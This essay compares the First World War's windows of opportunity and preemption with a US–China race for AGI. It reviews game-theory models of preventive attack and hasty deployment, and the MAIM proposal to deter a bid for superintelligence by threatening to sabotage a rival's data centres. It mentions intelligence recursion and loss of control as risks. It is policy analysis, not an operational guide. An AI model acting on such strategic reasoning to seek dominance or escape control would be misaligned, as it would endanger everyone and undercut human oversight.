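# Windows of opportunity and preemption in the race for AGI: the 1914 comparison

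## Van Evera's explanation of 1914: windows, first strikes and belief in the offensive

A window of opportunity is a period in which a state could attack on favorable terms and which its leaders expect to end. Leaders who think they will be weaker later have a reason to fight now. The case political scientists cite most often is the First World War. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Stephen Van Evera (1984) argued that European leaders went to war in 1914 partly because they thought that moving first would give them an advantage and that their best chance would soon pass. He traced both beliefs to overestimating how easy it was to attack. Writers on artificial intelligence now apply this reasoning to the competition between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The historian Odd Arne Westad,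 in *The Coming Storm* (2026), compares today's great-power rivalry more broadly with the years before 1914.

In 1914 the great powers of Europe were split between the Central Powers, Germany and Austria-Hungary, and the Entente of France, Russia and Britain. On June 28 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with German backing, sent Serbia an ultimatum on July 23 and declared war on July 28. Russia, Serbia's protector, then mobilised, calling up its reservists and beginning to move them by rail to the frontier. Germany mobilised in response and attacked through Luxembourg and Belgium towards France, and Britain entered the war on August 4. Historians call these weeks the July crisis.

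### Two kinds of attack and two kinds of window

A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years and that Germany should provoke a war while it could still win.

A state attacks preemptively when it thinks its rival is about to strike and wants to strike first. Van Evera extends the idea to mobilisation, because in 1914 mobilising first gave an army some of the advantages of striking first. His main example is Russia's general mobilisation of July 30. General Yanushkevich, the Russian chief of staff, explained it by saying that war with Germany was certain and that mobilising against Austria alone would have left the German front open.

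The difference matters for keeping the peace. Good evidence that the rival has no plans to attack this month may calm a leader who is tempted to preempt, but not one with a preventive motive, who worries about how strong the rival will be in three years.

A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state expects to be exposed to a rival that has grown stronger. German leaders expected theirs to open around 1916 or 1917, once Russia had enlarged its army and finished its strategic railways in Poland. Their window of opportunity was the summer of 1914, because a quarrel in the Balkans guaranteed that Austria would fight on Germany's side, which a quarrel over colonies would not have done. It also gave Germany a pretext that might keep Britain neutral.

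First-strike advantage is the military gain from attacking before the other side does. The German example is Liège, a Belgian fortress city that controlled a vital railway junction. The German army needed its bridges and tunnels intact to advance through Belgium. Moltke wrote before the war that Germany could take the city only by surprise, before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts.

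### How belief in easy attack leads to war

Van Evera starts with the "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders before 1914 that attack was much stronger than defence. Machine guns, repeating rifles, barbed wire and railways had in fact helped defenders, as the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown, but officers discounted the evidence. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, claimed to prove that faster-firing guns favoured the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders; if each fires ten times, they fire 10,000 more. He left out that the defenders shoot from cover at men crossing open ground. Civilians were similarly optimistic about politics. Many Germans thought that other states would give way to a strong power or join it, but in practice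 states tend to band together against one.

Belief in the offensive matters because it changes how much a small military lead is worth. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, considers a case in which one side outnumbers the other by 2 to 1 and a surprise move reverses the ratio. If an attacker needs 3 to 1 to conquer, the reversal changes little, because neither side can conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only 1.5 to 1, the first side could conquer its rival before the reversal but can be conquered after it, so the reward for moving first is very large.

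Slow changes in strength work the same way. A rival that grows over four years from equal strength to an advantage of 1.6 to 1 becomes a nuisance under the first assumption and a mortal threat under the second. So belief in easy attack enlarges windows as well as first-strike advantages. It also makes preventive war look workable, because a state with this belief thinks it can overrun a rising rival before the rival becomes stronger.

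The 1984 article then traces the effects on ordinary statecraft. Leaders mobilise early. They guard military plans more closely, since a leak could make them lose the war. Because the gains now seem worth the risk, they turn to the fait accompli, a sudden move that leaves others to accept the result or fight over it. They also want wider borders and tighter alliances.

Van Evera argues that a state's incentive to preempt depends on how secretly it can mobilise or attack, how far the secret move would shift the ratio of forces, and how much valuable territory the new ratio would allow it to take or hold. If any of these is zero, the state has no reason to go first. Belief in the offensive raises the amount of territory leaders expect to take or hold, so it could encourage preemption in 1914 only because leaders also believed that they or their enemies could mobilise unseen for a few days.

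### July 1914

Germany feared Russia well before the assassination. In 1913–14 the Russian government had adopted a "Great Programme" that would enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent and its officer corps by 29 per cent over four years. Jagow wrote on July 18 that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk a conflict if one arose. The Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wondered aloud whether there was any point in planting trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years. During the war he admitted that it had been "in a certain sense" a preventive one.

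The Central Powers chose surprise and speed. Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia without warning and declared war five days later, which a German diplomat explained as a way to forestall mediation. The plan was then to defeat Serbia quickly. These tactics left little time for a settlement that Russia could accept. They also hurt the Central Powers, because German leaders committed themselves before the Entente could warn them that it would fight. On July 6 Arthur Nicolson, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, saw no very urgent question in the rest of Europe. The ultimatum came seventeen days later, and Britain was at war twelve days after that.

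Russia began its first preparations in secret on the night of July 25. Its officers had reason to fear being late, because Russian intelligence had missed Austria's mobilisation in Galicia, on the Russian border, in 1912. Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, thought Germany could call up many of its reservists quietly, by personal notice. He also seems to have thought Russia could hide its own general mobilisation, ordered on July 30. But red posters announced it, and the German ambassador brought one to the foreign ministry the next morning.

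France took early measures from July 25 and tried to hide them too. General Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned the cabinet that once the Germans had started, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists.

Van Evera calculated that a state could gain at most about two to four days by mobilising first in secret. Governments detected most of their rivals' hidden measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within a day or two. The lead was small, but Joffre and his counterparts thought a lead of that length was decisive.

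Germany's plan to attack Liège meant that its mobilisation led directly to war. In principle an army can mobilise and then wait behind its frontier while diplomats talk. The German plan allowed no such pause, because special units had to enter Belgium and Luxembourg at once. German troops crossed into Luxembourg on August 1, the day Germany ordered full mobilisation. To protect the surprise, the General Staff kept the Liège operation secret from Bethmann Hollweg, Admiral Tirpitz of the navy and possibly the Kaiser. German diplomats never told the Entente plainly that German mobilisation meant war, and Van Evera guesses that the wish to hide the Liège operation was part of the reason. British officials spent the last days of peace on schemes that assumed there would still be time for diplomacy after the armies had mobilised, and they did not press Russia to hold back.

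There is little direct testimony about whether leaders acted to preempt their rivals, so Van Evera mostly infers their motives from what they believed and concealed. He counts five moves that could have been preemptive: early preparations by Russia and by France, Russia's partial and general mobilisations, and the attack on Liège. Governments tried to hide four of them. But Russia openly announced its partial mobilisation against Austria, and France held back full mobilisation until Germany had issued its ultimatums. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, thought that Germany could start mobilising two or three days after Russia and still finish sooner. Van Evera concludes that the war was preemptive only "in some modest measure". He is more confident that windows mattered, and calls them a key to German conduct.

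### Why a false belief did so much harm

Four years of trench warfare showed that a modest lead in men or days could not deliver a quick victory. The openings that German planners had rushed to exploit in August were, in Van Evera's word, a mirage. But leaders decide based on the war they expect, and the German plan was sensible on that basis. If Russia would soon be able to overrun Germany, and Germany could beat France in weeks by striking at once, then waiting was the reckless choice. The planners' premise was false, but only a war could have shown them that plainly.

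One state's mistake also endangered its neighbours. Russian officers followed the German talk of preventive war and concluded that Germany might use a Balkan conflict as an excuse to attack. They were right to worry, although the military theory behind that talk was wrong. Even a Russian general who understood how much trenches and machine guns favoured the defender would have had to prepare for a German offensive.

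In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera turns this into a general claim. He argues that real first-strike advantages, windows and opportunities for easy conquest are rare, so they explain only a moderate amount of war. But leaders often imagine them, and these imagined ones explain much more. He attributes about seven major wars since 1740 to dangers arising from real or perceived first-move advantages, and nine since 1756 to real or falsely perceived windows.

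Van Evera suggests that in 1914, leaders who understood the strength of defence could have let Russia finish its programme, sent their troops to their own trenches instead of across frontiers, and taken time to correct mistakes. Austria's quarrel with Serbia would then probably have stayed local. Nobody can test this, and it attributes a lot to a single belief, which is what critics focus on.

### Allies, long wars and the rarity of preemption

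Scott Sagan (1986), in *1914 Revisited*, agreed that the war plans of 1914 called for huge, rapid offensives that left no time for diplomacy, but disagreed about where the plans came from. He argued that governments needed to attack because they had allies to protect. If Germany sent most of its army against France, Russia could help only by invading Germany from the east; defending its own frontier would not have helped France. On this view, even officers who understood defensive firepower would have had to plan offensives.

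In his 1984 article, Van Evera argues the reverse, that allies clung to each other because each thought the others could fall quickly. If France had been confident of holding its own frontier, it would have needed a Russian offensive less and been freer to restrain Russia. This argument has some merit, but it does not refute Sagan's point, because a small ally such as Serbia could fall to a larger neighbour even if defenders generally had the advantage. By 1998 Van Evera acknowledged that states can need offensive forces to defend their allies. If so, correcting the generals' beliefs would have removed only some of the pressure to attack.

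Keir Lieber (2007) made the more damaging challenge in *The New History of World War I*, using newer archival research to argue that German leaders wanted to dominate the continent, expected the fighting to be long and bloody, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. The historian Stig Förster, one of Lieber's sources, found that senior German officers expected a war of attrition if the opening blows failed. Germany's decision not to invade the Netherlands fits this, since a neutral neighbour would let it keep importing goods during a long war. Lieber adds that the officers who best understood how destructive the war was likely to be were among the keenest to fight it, and that news of French and Russian mobilisation pleased the German military because it would let Germany appear to be defending itself.

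Some of this conflicts with Van Evera's evidence. Lieber says German planners were nearly certain by 1911 or 1912 that Britain would fight, while Van Evera quotes Jagow on July 26, 1914 as sure that Britain would stay neutral. Perhaps soldiers and diplomats expected different things, though Lieber also thinks the civilians shared the soldiers' main assumptions.

Jack Snyder, who had written about the cult of the offensive in the same 1984 journal issue as Van Evera, replied to Lieber the following year. As the title of their exchange, Snyder and Lieber (2008), *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*, indicates, the theorists were arguing over defensive realism, the school that traces many wars to states' search for security. Van Evera had tried to protect his argument from disputes about German aims as early as 1984. If German aims were aggressive, he wrote, the belief in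 easy conquest fed the ambition and the window thinking; if they were milder, it drove the hasty mobilisations. This answers the charge that Germany wanted the war, but not the evidence that the General Staff doubted a quick victory, which casts doubt on whether it believed conquest would be easy.

Yet Lieber's account is almost entirely consistent with Van Evera's argument about the window. Lieber also says that the German government thought a European war was inevitable and that 1914 was the best year to fight it. His account does weaken Van Evera's claim that such thinking requires faith in the offensive. A long war of attrition depends on men, money and factories, so a state that expects one has good reason to fear a neighbour whose resources are growing faster than its own. German leaders could have understood trench warfare and still have wanted to fight before 1917.

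The case for preemption is weaker. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classed three as preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Van Evera's list includes all three and is longer because he counts any war that grew out of the dangers of a first-move advantage, including the secrecy it encourages. He agrees that such an advantage rarely makes both sides fear a surprise attack at once. Reiter argues that preemptive wars are rare largely because the state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose political support it needs. German leaders reasoned similarly. Moltke had insisted in 1913 that the Slavs must start the war, and on July 27, 1914 Bethmann Hollweg said that Germany must seem forced into it. Because they were waiting for their enemy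 to mobilise first, they were not trying to preempt it, although Germany had planned a surprise attack on Belgium.

James Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found the European evidence for the broader theory linking offensive advantage to war "decidedly mixed". The long peace among nuclear powers fits the theory, as does the fact that neighbours fight far more often than distant states. Fearon also pointed out that easy conquest should make leaders more careful, since the loser may lose everything. Van Evera accepted the logic but replied that hardly any policymaker on record had reasoned that way.

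The preventive motive in Berlin and Vienna is the best-supported part of the argument about 1914, since Van Evera and his sharpest critic both describe it. The case for preemption now rests mainly on Russia and France. Lieber's evidence concerns German decisions, so it does not contradict the record that Sazonov and Joffre counted days and hid their first moves from Germany, which they had good reason to fear.

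## Why a race for AGI could tempt a state to attack first

In 1914 German leaders feared that within about three years Russia would be too strong to beat. Americans who want their country to race for advanced AI expect a larger shift in power, and perhaps a faster one. If China's leaders come to expect this shift too, they will have the same reason to attack that Moltke gave Jagow. The United States could also have a reason to attack if it is ahead and expects China to catch up.

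### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that states with it would completely dominate states without it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this passage and describes how advocates of a race build on it. These advocates argue that the United States must develop superintelligence first because it could not tolerate China doing so, that a race is inevitable anyway, and that hoping for an agreement with Beijing may be dangerously naive. They also argue that a coalition of democracies with a comfortable lead could take time over safety and then use its advantage to protect liberal democracy.

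In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and acquire AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime program that built the atomic bomb.

President Trump's position has been more mixed. His administration's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed US leadership in AI. But after meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said they had discussed guardrails for AI. The two leaders also told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

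China may not be racing to build AGI. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use and were not aiming for AGI. Stokes thinks that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that Chinese developers do not organise their work around it the way Silicon Valley developers do.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman reply that the advocates' own premises give China a reason to attack. To be decisive against a nuclear power, superintelligence would have to stop that power from retaliating with nuclear weapons. It would also have to arrive in a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. A Chinese government that believed this would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would know it had to act before the project was finished.

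Attacking the United States could bring nuclear retaliation, which would be as bad for China as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman think a government might still gamble that a limited attack would stay limited. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to destroy enough of them to wipe out the American lead. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, though in Van Evera's terms it is preventive.

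They consider three ways in which the United States might race without this danger, and reject each. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but China could monitor energy use, supply chains and the activity of researchers. Finally, China might hold back from attacking because it thought it could still win, but that would require a race so close that the United States would not have the lead that advocates of racing want to use for safety work.

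Tighter security can make an attack more tempting. If Chinese spies can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, China can keep pace with little effort. Preventing that theft takes away China's main alternative to force. A project concentrated in a few guarded sites is also easier to destroy in a single attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", a game in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. Neither state would want to break an agreement it trusted the other to keep, so a way to verify compliance might be enough to prevent the race.

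Much depends on the winner's payoff of 2, which Katzke and Futerman set low because they think even the winner would risk war, losing control of its AI, and the end of its own democracy. Someone who thinks the winner could manage those dangers would choose a higher number. If that number is above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

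### When attacking pays

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain why a declining state might fight even when both sides would prefer a deal. The rising state could promise to treat it well later in return for peace now, but the declining state knows that nothing will force the rising state to keep its word once it is stronger.

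A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose everything in dispute between the two states, now and in the future, is worth 1 in total. Let p1 be the declining state's chance of winning a war now, p2 its chance of winning one later, and c its cost of war. Let d be the weight of the future and 1 − d the weight of the present.

If the state attacks now, it can expect p1 − c. If it waits, the most its rival can do today is concede everything, which is worth 1 − d. Later the rival will concede only what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is p2 − c, or nothing if that is negative. So attacking pays when:

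p1 − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, p2 − c)

The table compares three cases, all with p1 = 0.6 and d = 0.9.

| Case | p2 | c | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Attack |
| Small shift, cheap war | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.505 | Wait |
| Large shift, costly war | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | Wait |

When the shift in power is large and the losses from war would be small, the declining state attacks even if its rival offers it everything today. A binding promise would prevent this war. If the rival could guarantee the declining state 45 per cent of the stakes later, waiting would be worth 50.5 per cent of the stakes. With the same shift but no guarantee, attacking is the better choice whenever the state's losses from war would be worth less than half of everything in dispute.

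A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, which is the best reason to expect restraint from both Washington and Beijing. The danger comes from leaders who think they would lose little by attacking, or who overestimate the coming shift. A leader who puts p2 at 0.1 when it is 0.55 will start a war that the true value does not justify.

### Who would attack, and how likely it is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply similar reasoning to AGI, using four variables: the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. The formula above rests on a pessimistic assumption about the last variable, that the rival will take whatever it can once it is stronger.

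Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios of how preventive pressure might lead to war, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Both conclusions remain in the final version, which the research organisation RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

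Katzke and Futerman stress a different danger, that the state that is behind will attack. The formula suggests one reason the leader might be more dangerous. Suppose that war lowers a state's payoff by 0.45 and that two states each expect their chance of winning to fall by 0.4. A state with a monopoly on AGI, whose chance will fall from 0.9 to 0.5, gets 0.45 by attacking and 0.145 by waiting. A state that is behind, whose chance will fall from 0.5 to 0.1, gets 0.05 by attacking and 0.1 by waiting. The monopolist would probably win a war now, but it will lose that advantage when its rival catches up.

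The state that is behind also has limited time to act. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes how a modest early lead could compound into extreme economic dominance, and finds that the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the danger of preventive war does not depend on the AI being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Making AI safe would not remove the pressure to act, because a rival may fear even an AI that obeys its makers perfectly.

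*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives some reasons to doubt that leaders would go to war over AGI. They have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine them fighting a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

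Some American policy analysts are already thinking about when to intervene. Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that the options include strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. (Others propose making the threat of sabotage a standing deterrent.)

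Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that people who advise governments may make leaders more willing to attack by warning them about how powerful AI could become.

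A country can reduce the temptation to attack it, whatever leaders believe about AGI, by spreading its computing across many hardened data centres and keeping spare capacity. An attacker then gains less by hitting any of them. Burdette and Demelash suggest this for the case where AGI depends on very large data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race.

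### Deploying AI too soon

A state could also hurry by deploying AI before it is safe, without attacking anyone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One country will build AGI first and receive A, and the other will receive B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm K, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

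Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than the shared cost K, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If K is larger, both can hold back, because neither gains by accelerating alone. But they can also get stuck racing, because each will accelerate if it expects the other to. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the countries race if K is 1 and can hold back if K is 3.

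Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which ordinary AI progress brings returns until AGI arrives. Even when the gain from racing exceeds the shared cost, both countries may hold back if caution brings higher returns before then. Those returns matter less if AGI is likely to arrive in the next round. Countries that hold back while AGI seems distant could therefore start racing when it seems close.

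Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. In this model, the race is already under way and each player is deciding when to deploy AGI. "Preemption" means deploying before a rival does, not attacking it militarily. Players who risk a harmful mistake would normally gain by waiting to learn more. But Tan assumes that the first to deploy takes almost everything, and that a disaster would hurt both players equally, whoever caused it. A player who waits faces the same expected harm from the rival's AGI, so the risk of disaster gives neither player a reason to let the other go first.

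Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 10 and the expected loss from disaster is 20. Going first is worth −10 and coming second is worth −20, so each player tries to go first. If the expected loss doubles to 40, the values become −30 and −40, and going first is still better by 10. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect to end up worse off, and finds that this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse. Smaller accidents would not stop the race either, because the winner would still take almost everything. As remedies, Tan proposes making players privately liable for the harm they cause and sharing the prize with the loser.

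The two models differ on whether fear of disaster can slow a race because they make different assumptions about waiting. Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose caution and so avoid the shared harm. Tan makes the strong assumption that if a player waits, the rival deploys anyway, with the same risk. If the rival might also wait, or would deploy a safer system, the harm from a disaster no longer cancels out of the decision, and players have a reason to be careful. Tan's result also depends heavily on the winner taking almost everything, which is disputed. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a follower might gain by learning from the leader, which would change the incentives in their model too.

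Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes attacks in a game-theoretic model of the race. In the simplest version, the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would give them the most economic growth. Adding preemptive strikes, or destabilising "wonder weapons" that AGI makes possible, worsens the competition. But when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, cooperation may become possible. This result is closer to Abraham and colleagues' than to Tan's.

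Fear of attack and haste in deployment could reinforce each other. A country that expects strikes on its data centres has a reason to finish building AGI sooner, and may skip safety tests to do it. Its rival then has less time to decide whether to strike.

### A crisis over Taiwan

A state may have a preventive motive for years and never act on it because war would be too damaging. That can change in a crisis, when leaders start to think war may come whatever they do. Taiwan is an obvious place for such a crisis to start, because China claims the island, the United States arms it, and Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

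Imagine that China blockades Taiwan and American forces move towards it. That week, American intelligence reports that AI systems in a Chinese laboratory are designing their own successors without human help. American leaders would now have a preventive reason to attack, because China might soon be much stronger, and a preemptive one, because Chinese forces might be about to hit American ships and bases. If the breakthrough were American, Chinese leaders would have the same two reasons.

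The costly war in the table shows how these motives combine. Attacking was worth 0 and waiting was worth 0.1, so the state waited. Suppose the rival might strike first, and being hit first would cut the state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4, leaving it with −0.2. Once leaders put the chance of a rival strike above one in three, waiting is worth less than 0, and they do better to attack. If being hit first did not hurt their chances of winning, attacking would not be the better choice, however likely they thought a rival strike was.

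Leaders who expect AGI to favour the first mover may also give themselves less time to think. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

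A state in such a crisis would probably have poor evidence of its rival's progress. AI progress inside a data centre is much harder to see than the mobilisations of 1914 were, and Stokes warns that there may be no single observable moment when AGI arrives. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A cautious leader would take that as a reason to wait, but a frightened one might assume the worst, and the rival could not easily prove otherwise.

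A case from spring 2026 shows how a false warning can arise, although it did not involve AGI or Taiwan. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that the report was false and that the military had been planning to act on it. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce it, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). Officials found the error shortly before they were due to board the ship (Geo News, *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship*, 2026).

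Boarding one ship would not necessarily have led to war, so Biddle's title may overstate the danger. But the report had spread through the military and prompted an operation before anyone caught the mistake. A search would at least have shown what the ship was carrying. American officials would have no such simple way to check a report that a Chinese laboratory had made a breakthrough. If forces were already facing each other around Taiwan, the officials might have only hours to try.

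## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the proposal, its critics and their replies

If states have reason to attack a rival's AI project before it succeeds, the threat of attack might deter the rival from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based *Superintelligence Strategy* on this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

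### The argument and the escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers will not wait passively while a rival approaches superintelligence, because the project endangers them however it turns out. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could break any earlier promise of restraint and develop weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence. If the rival loses control, the system could threaten everyone, including the rival's allies.

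Great powers also have the means to act. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and the best chips come through fragile supply chains. A government that expects sabotage should therefore decide that a bid for dominance is not worth making. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. They write in an appendix that they are not advocating attacks.

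They most want to deter an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. A six-month lead matters little if the rival can catch up in six months. But if automated research ran ten times faster, those six months would bring as much progress as five years at the old pace.

The proposed escalation ladder starts with covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally wider hostilities that threaten more than AI. A state would start near the bottom, so that its rival could see it was serious and still have a chance to back down.

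To keep this standoff from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance and build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also recommend inspections, eventually with the help of AI, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. They advise states not to fortify their AI projects, because a project that nobody could disrupt would look like a bid for dominance. They compare this restraint with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles.

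Deterrence is one of the strategy's three aims. The others are nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen the country's economy and armed forces.

These aims conflict over security. To keep a model away from terrorists, a company has to guard it well, but MAIM works best if the rival's spies can still see what the company is doing. In principle a government could ask for protection that stops criminals but not a great power, though the right level would be hard to set. Some American experts want to keep other states out too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the AI security field, recommends that the United States use threats such as economic sanctions to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging its AI systems.

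### Why sabotage is not like nuclear retaliation

Nuclear deterrence works because a state can retaliate after it has been attacked. Tan puts this in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the upfront cost of attacking. A first strike then pays only if the prize is worth more than:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

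Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. A first strike with a 90% chance of success is then worthwhile for any prize worth more than about 12, but at a 10% chance the prize has to be worth more than 910. A secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, keeps π low, so almost no prize is worth an attack.

Tan argues that the threat of retaliation does not restrain a race for AGI, because the loser could not carry it out. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to restrain the race with an earlier threat, that of sabotaging a rival's project. The sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, because a rival with a working superintelligence may be able to block any attack.

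This timing means that a state relying on MAIM has a closing window in which to act. A president who receives a doubtful warning of a nuclear attack can wait, because the country's submarines could still retaliate afterward, but a leader who receives a doubtful report of a breakthrough in a rival's laboratory may lose the chance to act by waiting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND makes the related point that the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the rule.

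Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD, and liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM does not need features that matter for retaliation. For example, the risk of losing its project may deter a state even if it would never learn who sabotaged it. They are right about this, and it answers several objections that only measure MAIM against MAD, but it does not remove the time pressure. The comparison with Iran also leaves out that Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them.

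### Watching a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. Satellites and trade records can reveal chips and data centres, but they may not reveal a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less than American companies spent on theirs, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and in many laboratories at once.

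A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, or it might miss a new model architecture that mattered far more. Arnold also describes how the fear of sabotage could escalate. If each side expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first, so a preventive policy also creates a motive for preemption.

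Other writers share this worry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so two governments may disagree about which is stronger. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the difficulty of observing the critical threshold as one of the first limits of the nuclear analogy.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any competition over superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would at least bring inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already pointed out that this is circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

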